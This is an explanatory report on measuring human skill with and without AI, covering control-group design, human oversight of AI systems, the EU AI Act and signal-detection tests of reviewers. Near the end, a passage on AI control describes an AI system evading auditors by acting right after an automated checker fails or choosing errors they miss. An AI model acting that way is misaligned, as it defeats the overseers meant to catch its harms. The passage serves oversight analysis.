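Even participants who follow every rule have some technology to help them. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running experiments on how AI affects people's performance. One pointed out that programmers had editors that completed words and lines before they had the AI assistant Copilot, and that people stop calling some tools AI once they are used to them. The help available to control groups, the participants who work without the AI under study, also varied widely. Some had only basic internet search, while others could use alternative software or ask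 human experts.

Two trials published in 2026 gave their control groups the internet but no language model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices do laboratory work in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The control group searched the web on laptops and phones the researchers supplied. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results. Participants could read discussion forums but could not post, email or use messaging apps.

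At the end of the study, four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI to help with it. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Four of 76 is a low rate for eight weeks, but it counts only those who admitted it, and the firewalls could not stop anyone from asking a chatbot at home. Members of the control group also became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, which gave them more reason to break the rule.

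Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) relied more on trust in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They told the control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. Their platform recorded any use of the AI models it hosted, but they could not rule out that participants had used AI elsewhere. They thought this unlikely because most participants in the written tasks were staff who worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for right answers. But without a bonus, people also have less reason to try hard, so the control group's scores may be a little low, which would make AI look more helpful than it was.

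Zhang and colleagues also compared novices who had AI with experts who did not, and the novices did better on three of four tests. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and help from colleagues. The test was reasonable, but it does not show that novices with AI would beat experts who had a whole afternoon and could consult colleagues.

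Turning off AI summaries does not recreate the internet of 2020, because AI may have written some of the pages in the search results. It also makes the control group less typical, since most people who search now see an AI answer first. Suppose someone can answer 30% of a set of questions with printed books, 45% with a search engine that has no AI, 60% with one that shows AI summaries, and 75% with a chatbot. The chatbot then adds 45 percentage points compared with books, 30 compared with search without AI, and 15 compared with search with AI summaries.

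The right control depends on the question. A government that wants to know what a new chatbot adds to the tools people already have should allow the AI summaries and accept 15 points as the answer. Researchers who want to track human skill over time should exclude them, because if the summaries improve, the control group's score will rise even if its members have learned nothing, and that rise could hide a decline in their skill. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which the comparison shifts too gradually for anyone to notice.

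Old baselines often don't help resolve this, because researchers documented them poorly. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough for reliable comparisons, although people often call AI models "super-human" based on such comparisons. If researchers did not state in a 2023 report whether participants could use ChatGPT, a reader today has little chance of finding out.

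### What researchers can still do

METR proposed six ways to continue its research. One is to assign fixed tasks instead of letting developers choose their own, so that nobody can withhold a task they would hate to do without AI. But people can still refuse to take part, and fixed tasks lose much of the realism of the original trial, in which developers worked on projects they knew well.

METR tried this approach in November 2026, but everyone in its pilot used AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This design compares two models well without asking anyone to give up AI, but it cannot show how well people would do without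 either model or whether their unaided skill has fallen. Researchers could compare each new model with the last, as in a series of bridge studies, but the first comparison would still need people working without AI.

METR also considered assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none. This would stop developers from picking tasks that suit the condition, but more of them would probably refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

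Higher pay should bring some of them back, and METR suggests combining it with shorter, more intensive experiments. A developer who would not give up AI for a month might do so for two well-paid days. But two days are not enough for the long tasks that capable AI systems can now do, and paying people to do those tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people do each task would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR needs such tasks because it rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. According to METR, the tasks it first used for these ratings mostly took people eight hours or less, and by early 2026 the best models could do nearly all the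 tasks even in an expanded set.

Pay that depends on results also rewards people who secretly use AI, so researchers should supervise the sessions. They can hold them in a room with an invigilator and computers that block AI, as in an exam. This is the surest way to know what help people had, but it excludes people who cannot travel and is hard to keep up for a project of several weeks. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that an amnesty can also help. At the end of the study, participants can admit to using AI without penalty, and researchers can leave out their data. But the people who broke the rule may be those who found the work hardest, so leaving them out could make the control group look better than it was. Researchers should report the results with and without them, as Hong and colleagues did.

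Researchers can avoid refusals by studying records of ordinary work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It found that the tools raised coding productivity, but that AI agents also created a bottleneck in code review, where people check changes to a program. The method requires some firms that have not yet adopted the tools, and those are likely to become rare. It also measures firms' output, not what their employees can do without AI. An employer about to introduce AI could measure this cheaply by testing staff beforehand and giving the tool to different teams at different times.

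METR's remaining proposals are to improve questionnaires and to test AI agents working alone. These methods don't require anyone to give up AI, but they don't measure unaided human skill either. Questionnaires can at least record how much each participant normally uses AI, which later researchers will need to know.

Full reporting is the easiest improvement. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, recommends that developers state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three companies' reports with the standard as a whole and found noticeable gaps, though the companies had published those reports before the standard came out. A report should also name the search engine and say whether its AI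 summaries were on, because "internet access" is no longer an adequate description. However, a complete list of permitted tools does not show whether participants used only those tools.

Collecting baselines now is the most urgent of these measures, because many people who learned their jobs before generative AI are still working. Researchers could test them under supervision and archive the tasks, individual answers, completion times and exact rules on help. They would have to keep the tasks secret, or the answers might reach AI models and future participants. Some tasks will go out of date, as NAEP's slide-rule questions did. Many professionals have already used AI for several years, so a baseline from 2026 may include some loss of skill. An archive can reveal a later decline only if researchers in 2030 can persuade a new group to do the same tasks without AI.

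## Which skills people need to supervise AI

Researchers who can measure only a few unaided baselines should start with the skills that people will still need. Many skills that AI takes over can fade without much harm, but some should be kept, mainly because people have to supervise AI systems.

A hospital pharmacist who supervises an AI system that works out drug doses from patients' records has three reasons to know about doses, and each calls for different skills. If she can't judge a dose without the system, she will probably repeat its mistakes. If the system fails during a busy night, someone has to work out the doses. And someone has to decide whether the hospital should use the system at all, and for which patients.

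### Checks that share the system's errors

Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 doses wrong. If the pharmacist works out each dose independently and catches 80% of the mistakes, 10 reach patients. Now suppose she instead asks an AI assistant whether each dose looks right, and 40 of the 50 mistakes come from a type of lab report that the assistant misreads in the same way as the system. She misses all 40. If she still catches 80% of the other 10, 42 mistakes reach patients.

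The value of a check depends on how often it catches the system's errors, which overall accuracy can hide. If a system recommends the right dose 95% of the time, a pharmacist who approved every dose without looking would be right 95% of the time without catching any errors.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from Baum and Laux in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. An overseer and an AI system are complementary if each forms a judgement independently, and hybrid if the way the system represents a case partly shapes the overseer's judgement. Faas and colleagues hold that an overseer can assess a system effectively only if her judgement is at least partly independent of it.

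Overseers can lose that independence without noticing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review which found that experts have this bias too, and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

However, software can also provide an independent check in place of an unaided person. A simple program that compares each dose with a published maximum may catch errors that a tired pharmacist would miss. A second AI model could help too, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Human skill is most valuable as a check when all the available tools are likely to go wrong in the same way.

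### Taking over when the system fails

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem of taking over from a machine, mainly in industrial plants. Designers automated whatever they could. Operators got less practice as a result, but still had to watch the controls and step in when something went wrong.

Bainbridge distinguished between physical skill, knowledge and awareness of the current situation. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments. An operator who is out of practice may overshoot repeatedly, and then cannot tell whether odd readings come from a fault or from their own corrections. Knowledge fades without frequent use. People build it by acting on it and seeing the results, and a classroom course cannot replace that experience.

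People need time to become aware of what is happening in a system. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called in by an alarm has to act without that preparation. Practice alone does not solve this, since even an excellent pharmacist called in at 3 a.m. has to find out which drugs each patient has already had.

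In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants, and Bainbridge also raised the concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Companies that use AI to write software may be in the same position, because many of the people who check the code learned to program without AI.

She proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The systems that fail least often may therefore need the most spending on training.

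But some systems don't need a person who can take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and an automatic response where a failure develops within seconds. For example, a company can switch off an AI system that drafts advertisements until it is repaired. Unaided skill matters most when the work cannot wait but a person still has time to do it, as with the pharmacist's doses.

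A system can also run normally on a case unlike those it was built for, such as a patient with a very rare disorder. No alarm sounds, so someone has to recognise that the case is unusual before anyone can take over. Bainbridge noted a similar danger in automatic controls, which can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is out of control.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users have to pursue their own goals while approving an agent's actions, and the agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than they can review them. They tire of approving requests and stop reading them closely. Interviews with experienced developers showed that some treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, or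 assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. As people do less of the work themselves, they also lose the knowledge they need to notice mistakes.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident, skimmable summaries, which makes the next check harder. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

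The slogan is stronger than the evidence supports. Many of the studies Mitchell and colleagues cite concern people who used AI to do their own work, so any loss of skill may come from handing over the work rather than from checking it. Someone who spends their days carefully reviewing AI-written contracts might get better at reviewing contracts. Mitchell and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who both use an agent and oversee it, and their argument is more convincing for that group. But there is still little evidence that AI makes experts lose skill.

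Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Their best reply is that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while its plan is still running. They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and record their own decision before they see the agent's. Recording a decision first only helps overseers who know enough to make one. The proposals draw on research on earlier automation and have not been tested together on agents.

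### Judging the tool itself

A company usually automates a decision because the computer makes it better than a person, and then asks a person to make sure the computer is doing it well. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". A person cannot check a faster and more thorough calculation as it happens, and can only decide whether the results seem acceptable. If the company has already found human judgement inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail.

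This is also a problem for people who defend unaided skill. If the AI system chooses doses better than any pharmacist, practice will not enable a pharmacist to overrule it correctly in the hardest cases.

A supervisor who can't do a task herself may still be able to judge an AI system by its results. Patients can compare surgeons' survival rates without knowing how to operate, and a hospital can count overdoses before and after it adopts a dosing system. This works best when results come quickly and people agree on what a good result is. It works much less well for a research plan whose value may not be clear for ten years, or for a history essay on which two good historians disagree. In such cases, whoever judges the system needs to know the field.

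Someone also has to ask whether the system is pursuing the right goal. A system designed only to avoid overdoses could do so by giving every patient too little. Seeing why that is bad takes medical knowledge, but no skill in calculating doses.

No single person needs all these skills. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital in which a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, and a committee can restrict which patients the system is used for. The radiologist must be able to read a scan, while the safety officer mainly needs to understand error rates and their consequences.

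Supervisors also need to find out whether their judgements were right. Faas and colleagues spent three months with eight tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students on a statistics course. The tutors knew the subject and kept using that knowledge to teach tutorials and mark exercises, but they found the reviewing repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer used their feedback only once to update the assistant. This is a small sample from one course, but the tutors' complaint fits Bainbridge's view that people develop knowledge by using it and seeing the results.

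### The case for assessing people with their tools

The pharmacist will probably always have a computer, a calculator and reference books at work, so testing her without them may seem odd. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further and argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. When he looks up a museum's address in his notebook, they argued, the notebook does what memory does for other people, so it should count as part of his memory. On this view, taking away Otto's notebook before a memory test damages the memory being tested, as a head injury would damage someone else's.

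Perkins's argument for assessing the "person-plus" applies a similar idea to schools. By this reasoning, anyone who wants to test a person without a tool has to say when the person will be without it. The chance that a computer might one day fail is a weak justification if the hospital has a backup computer.

But Clark and Chalmers counted the notebook as part of Otto's mind partly because he trusts it automatically. A supervisor should not automatically trust the system she is checking. The pharmacist can treat her calculator and dose tables as extensions of her mind, but not the dosing system. The extended-mind argument therefore supports testing her with every tool she will have at work except the dosing system, because she is supposed to judge its output.

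Judging work may also take less skill than producing it. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can check that 83 × 97 works. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook. Schools, publishers and courts rely on people who assess work they could not have produced.

Omissions are harder to catch than other mistakes. Someone checking a contract, for example, has to know which clauses it should contain. Checking can also take as long as doing the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists considered how to oversee an AI system that graded tests. Most first planned to grade every test themselves and compare the results. On reflection, they preferred to check a selection, including tests with full marks or no marks and tests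 with unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse. To choose well, they needed to know how the AI tends to fail as well as how to grade.

People can also use AI to help them check. In an early experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. They did better than the chatbot alone and better than they did without it.

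*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) had people check whether debt cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, with or without an AI assistant. In a default judgment, a court rules for the party that sued because the other side did not respond. People with the assistant made 62% fewer errors about the balance when the lender wrote off the debt, 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and 47% fewer about the last payment and whether the time limit for suing had passed. They were also 24% to 34% faster. A court that required unaided review would have made more errors and worked more slowly.

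The kind of help people get affects how well they check AI's work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated the accuracy of AI-written sentences, some with help from an AI fact-checker. The help made them more accurate, but they relied on the fact-checker too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

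*Confirmation bias* (2025) was less encouraging. In one of its two studies, participants judged long answers written by GPT-4 and could research them online. One group also had research guidance from GPT-4 but did no better overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. *Confirmation bias* also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

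The contrast between the court study and the GPT-4 study fits the argument about shared errors. The court assistant helped people check documents that other people had submitted, while GPT-4 helped people check its own answers. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so this is only one possible explanation.

Reviewers' average accuracy can also rise with AI help while their accuracy falls in the cases that matter most to a supervisor, those where the AI is wrong. In an invented example, reviewers working alone judge 800 of 1,000 filings correctly. They then get an assistant that is right about 900 of the filings. With its help they judge 855 of those 900 correctly, but only 40 of the 100 it gets wrong, for a total of 895. If they had been equally accurate on all the filings when working alone, they would have got 80 of those 100 right, twice as many as with the assistant. A court that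 wants the fewest mistakes should use the assistant, but if it also relies on the reviewers to notice the assistant's errors, it needs to measure their accuracy on the filings the assistant gets wrong.

### When a machine checks the proof

Mathematics is the best example of supervision that needs very little unaided skill. Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program at its core checks that each step follows from the rules. If an AI model writes a proof of 50,000 lines and Lean accepts it, no one has to read it to know that the proof is correct. The check is not affected by the AI's errors, and it works just as well if the AI is far better at mathematics than anyone alive.

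But Lean only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, and someone has to judge whether that statement matches the intended claim. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone writes it for Lean as the statement that for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, such that p − q ≤ 2.

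Whoever wrote this reasonable-looking statement forgot that q might be the larger prime. If N is 100, then 101 and 211 satisfy the condition, because 101 − 211 is −110. The proof therefore needs only the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept that proof, but it would show nothing about twin primes.

A mathematician could catch this mistake by trying a few numbers, and a second AI model probably could too. Such mistakes are harder to catch when a statement rests on a long chain of new definitions, any of which might differ slightly from what mathematicians mean. If an AI wrote those definitions, someone has to read them as carefully as the final statement. Lean can also list the assumptions a proof relies on, and someone should check that the proof adds no unproved ones.

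Reading a formal statement takes much less work than finding or checking a long proof, so the example supports the view that judging can be easier than producing. But mathematicians have usually learned what definitions mean by proving things with them. Nobody yet knows whether people who leave all the proofs to AI would learn to read the statements well enough.

Few other fields have anything like Lean. Programmers can sometimes prove that software meets a specification, but the specification may omit something important. A proof that an online shop never charges a customer twice does not show that the shop charges the right price. Ordinary software tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. In medicine, law, history and public policy, no one can write down exactly what makes an answer correct, so no program can certify one.

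Even in those fields, a program can check some parts of the work, such as whether a dose is below the maximum for a patient's weight or whether a lawsuit was filed before the deadline. But it cannot determine whether the patient should take the drug or whether a witness is believable. People who supervise AI in these fields will therefore need skill mostly in the parts of the work that are hardest to state exactly, which are also the hardest to test.

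### What European law asks of supervisors

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which can include systems that grade students. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to override or stop the system and to remain aware of automation bias.

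For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. No other rule in the article comes as close to requiring an independent check.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

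Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules will cover systems already in use by those dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

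The amendment did not change the wording of either oversight duty, but it weakened a more general duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. A hospital that uses a high-risk system will still need competent overseers under Article 26, but the Act does not define "necessary competence".

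Gan and Gan point out that the Act also does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could cope if an automated component became unavailable. For example, a radiologist who qualified in 2015 may have the right certificate but not have read a scan unaided for years.

Other safety rules are much more specific. Gan and Gan describe the American requirements for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume, and all operators take an operating test every year. An American airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. But such rules are useful only if they measure the right experience, and government auditors found in 2016 that the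 aviation regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

The AI Act covers systems as different as exam graders and medical devices, so a single practice requirement for all of them would make little sense. The Act could still require each deployer to state what its overseers must be able to do without the system, and to test regularly whether they can do it.

The duty concerning automation bias also has problems. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If a hospital gives its pharmacist ten seconds per dose, the pharmacist will probably approve doses automatically, whatever warning the provider displays. Making people aware of the bias is also a weak remedy if, as the 2010 review found, instructions do not prevent it.

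Technical standards and official guidelines may fill some of these gaps. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development. The European Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, where it could explain what competence means and how often deployers should test it.

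### Supervisory tasks and the skills they require

| Task | Skill needed | Must someone have it without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the steps of a proof written in Lean | None, because Lean checks them | No |
| Judge whether a formal statement says what was meant | Understanding the definitions and the mathematics | Yes, though AI can suggest cases to try |
| Find errors in work that no program can certify | Recognising faulty work in that field | Yes, enough to reach a view without the system being checked; independent tools can help |
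| Take over urgent work | Doing the work and knowing the current situation | Yes, with recent practice, unless an independent backup can do it |
| Stop a system whose work can wait | Noticing trouble and knowing how to stop the system safely | Yes, but this takes little skill in the work itself |
| Judge a system by its past results | Choosing fair samples and understanding error rates | Not entirely; independent software can do the calculations |
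| Decide what a system should aim for and where to use it | Knowing the purpose of the work and the cost of mistakes | Yes, though AI can supply evidence and options |

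## How to measure a supervisor's skill with and without the tool

A hospital that relies on its pharmacist to notice wrong doses should measure how many she notices without the dosing system's help. It also has to count how often she rejects correct doses, because a pharmacist who rejected every dose would catch every error but leave patients without their drugs.

### Sensitivity

Signal detection theory combines the two counts. A hit is a faulty case that the reviewer rejects, and a false alarm is a sound case that she rejects. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

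d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a standard normal score, the number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 5% into −1.645. Someone who guesses rejects faulty and sound cases equally often, so her d′ is 0.

The theory assumes that each case strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious, and that she rejects those above some threshold. Faulty cases look more suspicious on average than sound ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If she lowers her threshold, she catches more errors and raises more false alarms, but her d′ stays the same. For example, a reviewer who rejects 50% of faulty cases and 5% of sound ones has a d′ of 1.645. A reviewer who rejects 79% of faulty cases and 20% of sound ones has the same d′, and catches more errors only because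 her threshold is lower.

Gan and Gan use d′ to measure how much of a team's performance comes from its automated checker. In their main example, the team catches 50% of errors alone and 91.1% with the checker, with a 5% false-alarm rate in both cases. Its d′ is 0 + 1.645 = 1.645 alone and 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993 with the checker. When two sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add up, so the checker's contribution is the difference between the squares, 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25.

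People with no training in the task would score 0.25 on this squared scale, enough to catch about 13% of errors. The team's expertise accounts for the remaining 2.46 of its score. For the team to catch 90% of errors alone, its expertise would have to contribute 8.31, more than three times as much. Nobody knows how hours of training convert into these units, so the team would not necessarily need three times as many hours.

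### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Gan and Gan put this measure into a model of an organisation that pays to keep its staff skilled. In each period, the organisation chooses how much routine work staff do by hand for practice and how much extra training they get. Both cost money, and so do uncaught errors. The organisation picks the combination with the lowest expected cost over time.

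| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model with invented parameters, and nobody has observed them in a real organisation. In the model, skill declines because a more skilled reviewer catches few additional errors when the checker already catches nearly everything, so practice is no longer worthwhile. The managers foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from errors, so neither carelessness nor selfishness explains the result. If the organisation with the intermediate checker bore only 30% of the harm, it would keep even less skill and catch 23% of errors when the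 checker failed, instead of 50%.

The numbers depend on several assumptions. People lose 15% of their skill each period unless practice or training replaces it. The checker is unavailable 20% of the time, in outages that last about eight periods on average, and it supplies no information during an outage. Errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. The table also includes a case in which the checker fails after a long period of normal service, when skill is at its lowest.

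The most important assumption is that people and the checker supply the same kind of evidence, so that more of one makes the other less valuable. Some tools make people more valuable instead. For example, a scanner that produces detailed but ambiguous images may make an expert more useful, so a hospital that bought one would have a reason to train more experts. In the model, people and the checker can also make each other more valuable when the limit on false alarms is below about 2.3%, if together they still catch fewer than half of the errors.

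The organisation with the best checker still does better overall. Over a long simulated history, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the worst checker. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Its managers have chosen well if all errors do similar harm, but badly if a few errors during an interruption could be catastrophic. Requiring every organisation to be able to catch at least half of the errors at any time would raise costs by about 15% for the one with the best checker and not at all for the other two.

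Errors could also cluster during the outages. Gan and Gan mention AI control, an approach to safety in which people audit the work of an AI system that might be trying to cause harm. Such a system would be most likely to escape detection if it acted just after the checker failed, when the weakest team misses 78.5% of errors. A minimum standard that applies at all times gives some protection against this. But the model does not cover an AI system that also picks the kinds of error its auditors are worst at finding.

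### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation can plan to retrain its staff once the checker fails, but the training takes time to help. Suppose its staff need a capability of 1 to do the checking alone, they lose 10% of their capability each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. A team that starts at 1 drops to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 before the training has any effect. To still have 1 in the last of those periods, it has to start with

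1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

A team that must always catch at least 50% of errors, at 5% false alarms, would need to be catching about 60% when the checker fails. A team that must always catch at least 90% would need to start at about 96%. A hospital whose pharmacists only just pass their test therefore has no margin for a drop in performance.

The team can start lower if newly trained colleagues are already due to arrive, or if checking by hand during the outage maintains the team's skill. Checking by hand seems likely to do so where people soon learn whether they were right.

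The length of each outage matters as well as the total downtime. A checker that fails for one day in every five is available 80% of the time, and so is one that fails for ten weeks in every fifty. Retraining that takes a month is useless for a one-day failure but could help for most of a ten-week failure.

A team can also make up for weak skills by rejecting more of what it reviews. In the model, if the weakest team accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, it catches 50.6% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5%. If it reviewed 10,000 software changes, 100 of them faulty, it would catch about 51 faulty changes instead of about 22, but it would also hold up 1,980 sound ones instead of 495. A company may be able to tolerate that delay for a week, but a hospital that held up a fifth of its correct doses would harm patients.

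### A test procedure

An organisation needs to know its staff's d′ to use any of these calculations. Gan and Gan propose a way to measure it, which the hospital could adapt for its pharmacists.

To measure how well a pharmacist catches errors with and without the dosing system, a hospital should start by naming the class of error. "Wrong doses" is too broad, because she may be good at spotting a misplaced decimal point and bad at spotting a dose that is too high for someone with failing kidneys. The hospital should also decide how quickly she has to respond and what information she would still have in an outage. If the dosing system displays the lab results, she might lose those too.

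Next, the hospital needs faulty cases. If one dose in 200 is wrong, it would have to collect 20,000 real doses to get 100 errors, and it would not know about the errors that everybody missed. So it plants known errors among cases that experts have independently confirmed to be sound. Software testers have planted faults in programs since at least the 1970s. For reviewers of AI-produced research, Gan and Gan suggest planting a reversed sign, an unsuitable statistical test, or data leaked from a model's training set into its test set.

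AI can help write the planted errors. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) describes a test in which 171 neuroscience experts had to tell the abstracts of real studies from versions that GPT-4 had altered, with the two shown side by side. An altered abstract might report that something increased when it had decreased, but it still read coherently. A supervisor has a harder job, because she sees a single piece of work and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. A test of supervision should therefore present cases one at a time, which also lets the examiner count false alarms.

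Each pharmacist then judges one set of cases with the dosing system and a comparable set without it. The hospital should decide at random which set she judges with the system, so that an easier set does not favour either condition. She keeps her calculator and reference books for both sets.

The hospital should also score the system alone on the same cases. In Gan and Gan's example, the checker's squared d′ is 6.25, so it would catch about 80% of errors alone at 5% false alarms. The people catch 50% alone and 91.1% with the checker, so they are making full use of it. If they had caught only 80% with it, they would have added nothing to the checker's performance, even though they can catch half of the errors alone.

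The likely explanations for a shortfall like that are that reviewers defer to the checker, which is automation bias, or that they miss the same errors it does. The examiner can tell these apart from the errors the checker misses. If reviewers catch many of those errors when they work alone but few when the checker is on, they are deferring to it. A checker that gives only a pass or a fail can also cause part of the shortfall, because reviewers can't see how close the decision was.

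*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. A study that compared people with AI only to people without it would have counted many of these combinations as successes. The experiments used older AI systems and very different tasks, so the average does not predict how a particular team will do.

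People may also need time to learn when to trust a tool. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed that evidence and found that AI explanations were associated with better joint results when people also learned whether their answers were right, and with worse results when they did not. So the hospital should tell pharmacists which planted errors they missed. Because this feedback is also training, the hospital has to record it and use new cases next time.

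The last step is to repeat the test at intervals and record how much unaided checking each person has done in between. Without that record, the hospital could see that skill had fallen but would not know whether more practice might have prevented it. The hospital should also retest the dosing system, because its d′ may have dropped without warning if patients or drugs have changed since it was built.

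### What the test can and cannot detect

With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the standard error of d′ in Gan and Gan's example is about 0.25. A pharmacist who catches 50% of errors in the test, with a 5% false-alarm rate, might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Using 400 clean cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases when false alarms are rare.

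A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases can distinguish a team that catches half of the errors from one that catches 90%. It can't detect the loss of skill over one period in the model, which would lower the share caught from 50% to about 45%. To distinguish a fall that small from chance, each round of testing would need roughly 3,500 faulty and 3,500 clean cases. A large organisation could reach that number by combining the results of 35 reviewers, but a small hospital would have to test at longer intervals and hope to notice a bigger fall before it mattered.

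The formula also assumes that faulty cases vary as much as sound ones in how suspicious they look. Faulty cases may well vary more, since some errors are glaring and others almost invisible. Two equally skilled reviewers with different thresholds could then get different d′ scores. Examiners can check for unequal variation by asking reviewers to rate their confidence in each decision, and if they find it, they can use a version of the index that allows for it.

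### Separate scores for working alone and working with AI

A team's results show what the tool adds on average, but a manager who has to choose supervisors needs to know how each person does with and without it. Riedl and Weidmann estimated the two abilities separately for the 667 people in their reasoning experiment, using an extended item response model. In its simplest form, a person's chance P of solving a problem of difficulty b is

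logit P = θ − b when she works alone, and

logit P = κ − b when she works with AI

where θ is her solo ability and κ her ability with AI. Suppose two analysts both have a θ of 0, but one has a κ of 2 and the other a κ of 1. On a problem of difficulty 0, each has a 50% chance alone. With AI their chances are 88% and 73%. Solo tests would show no difference between them, and tests with AI would not reveal that they would be equally good in an outage.

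*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) gives more of the statistics behind this result. Treating θ and κ as separate abilities improved the fit to the data by about five standard errors. People's gains on problems the AI could solve had a correlation of 0.80 (interval 0.53 to 0.96) with their gains on problems it could not. If people had just copied the AI's answers, they would have gained only where it was right. So κ seems to include some skill in using a fallible tool, which a supervisor needs.

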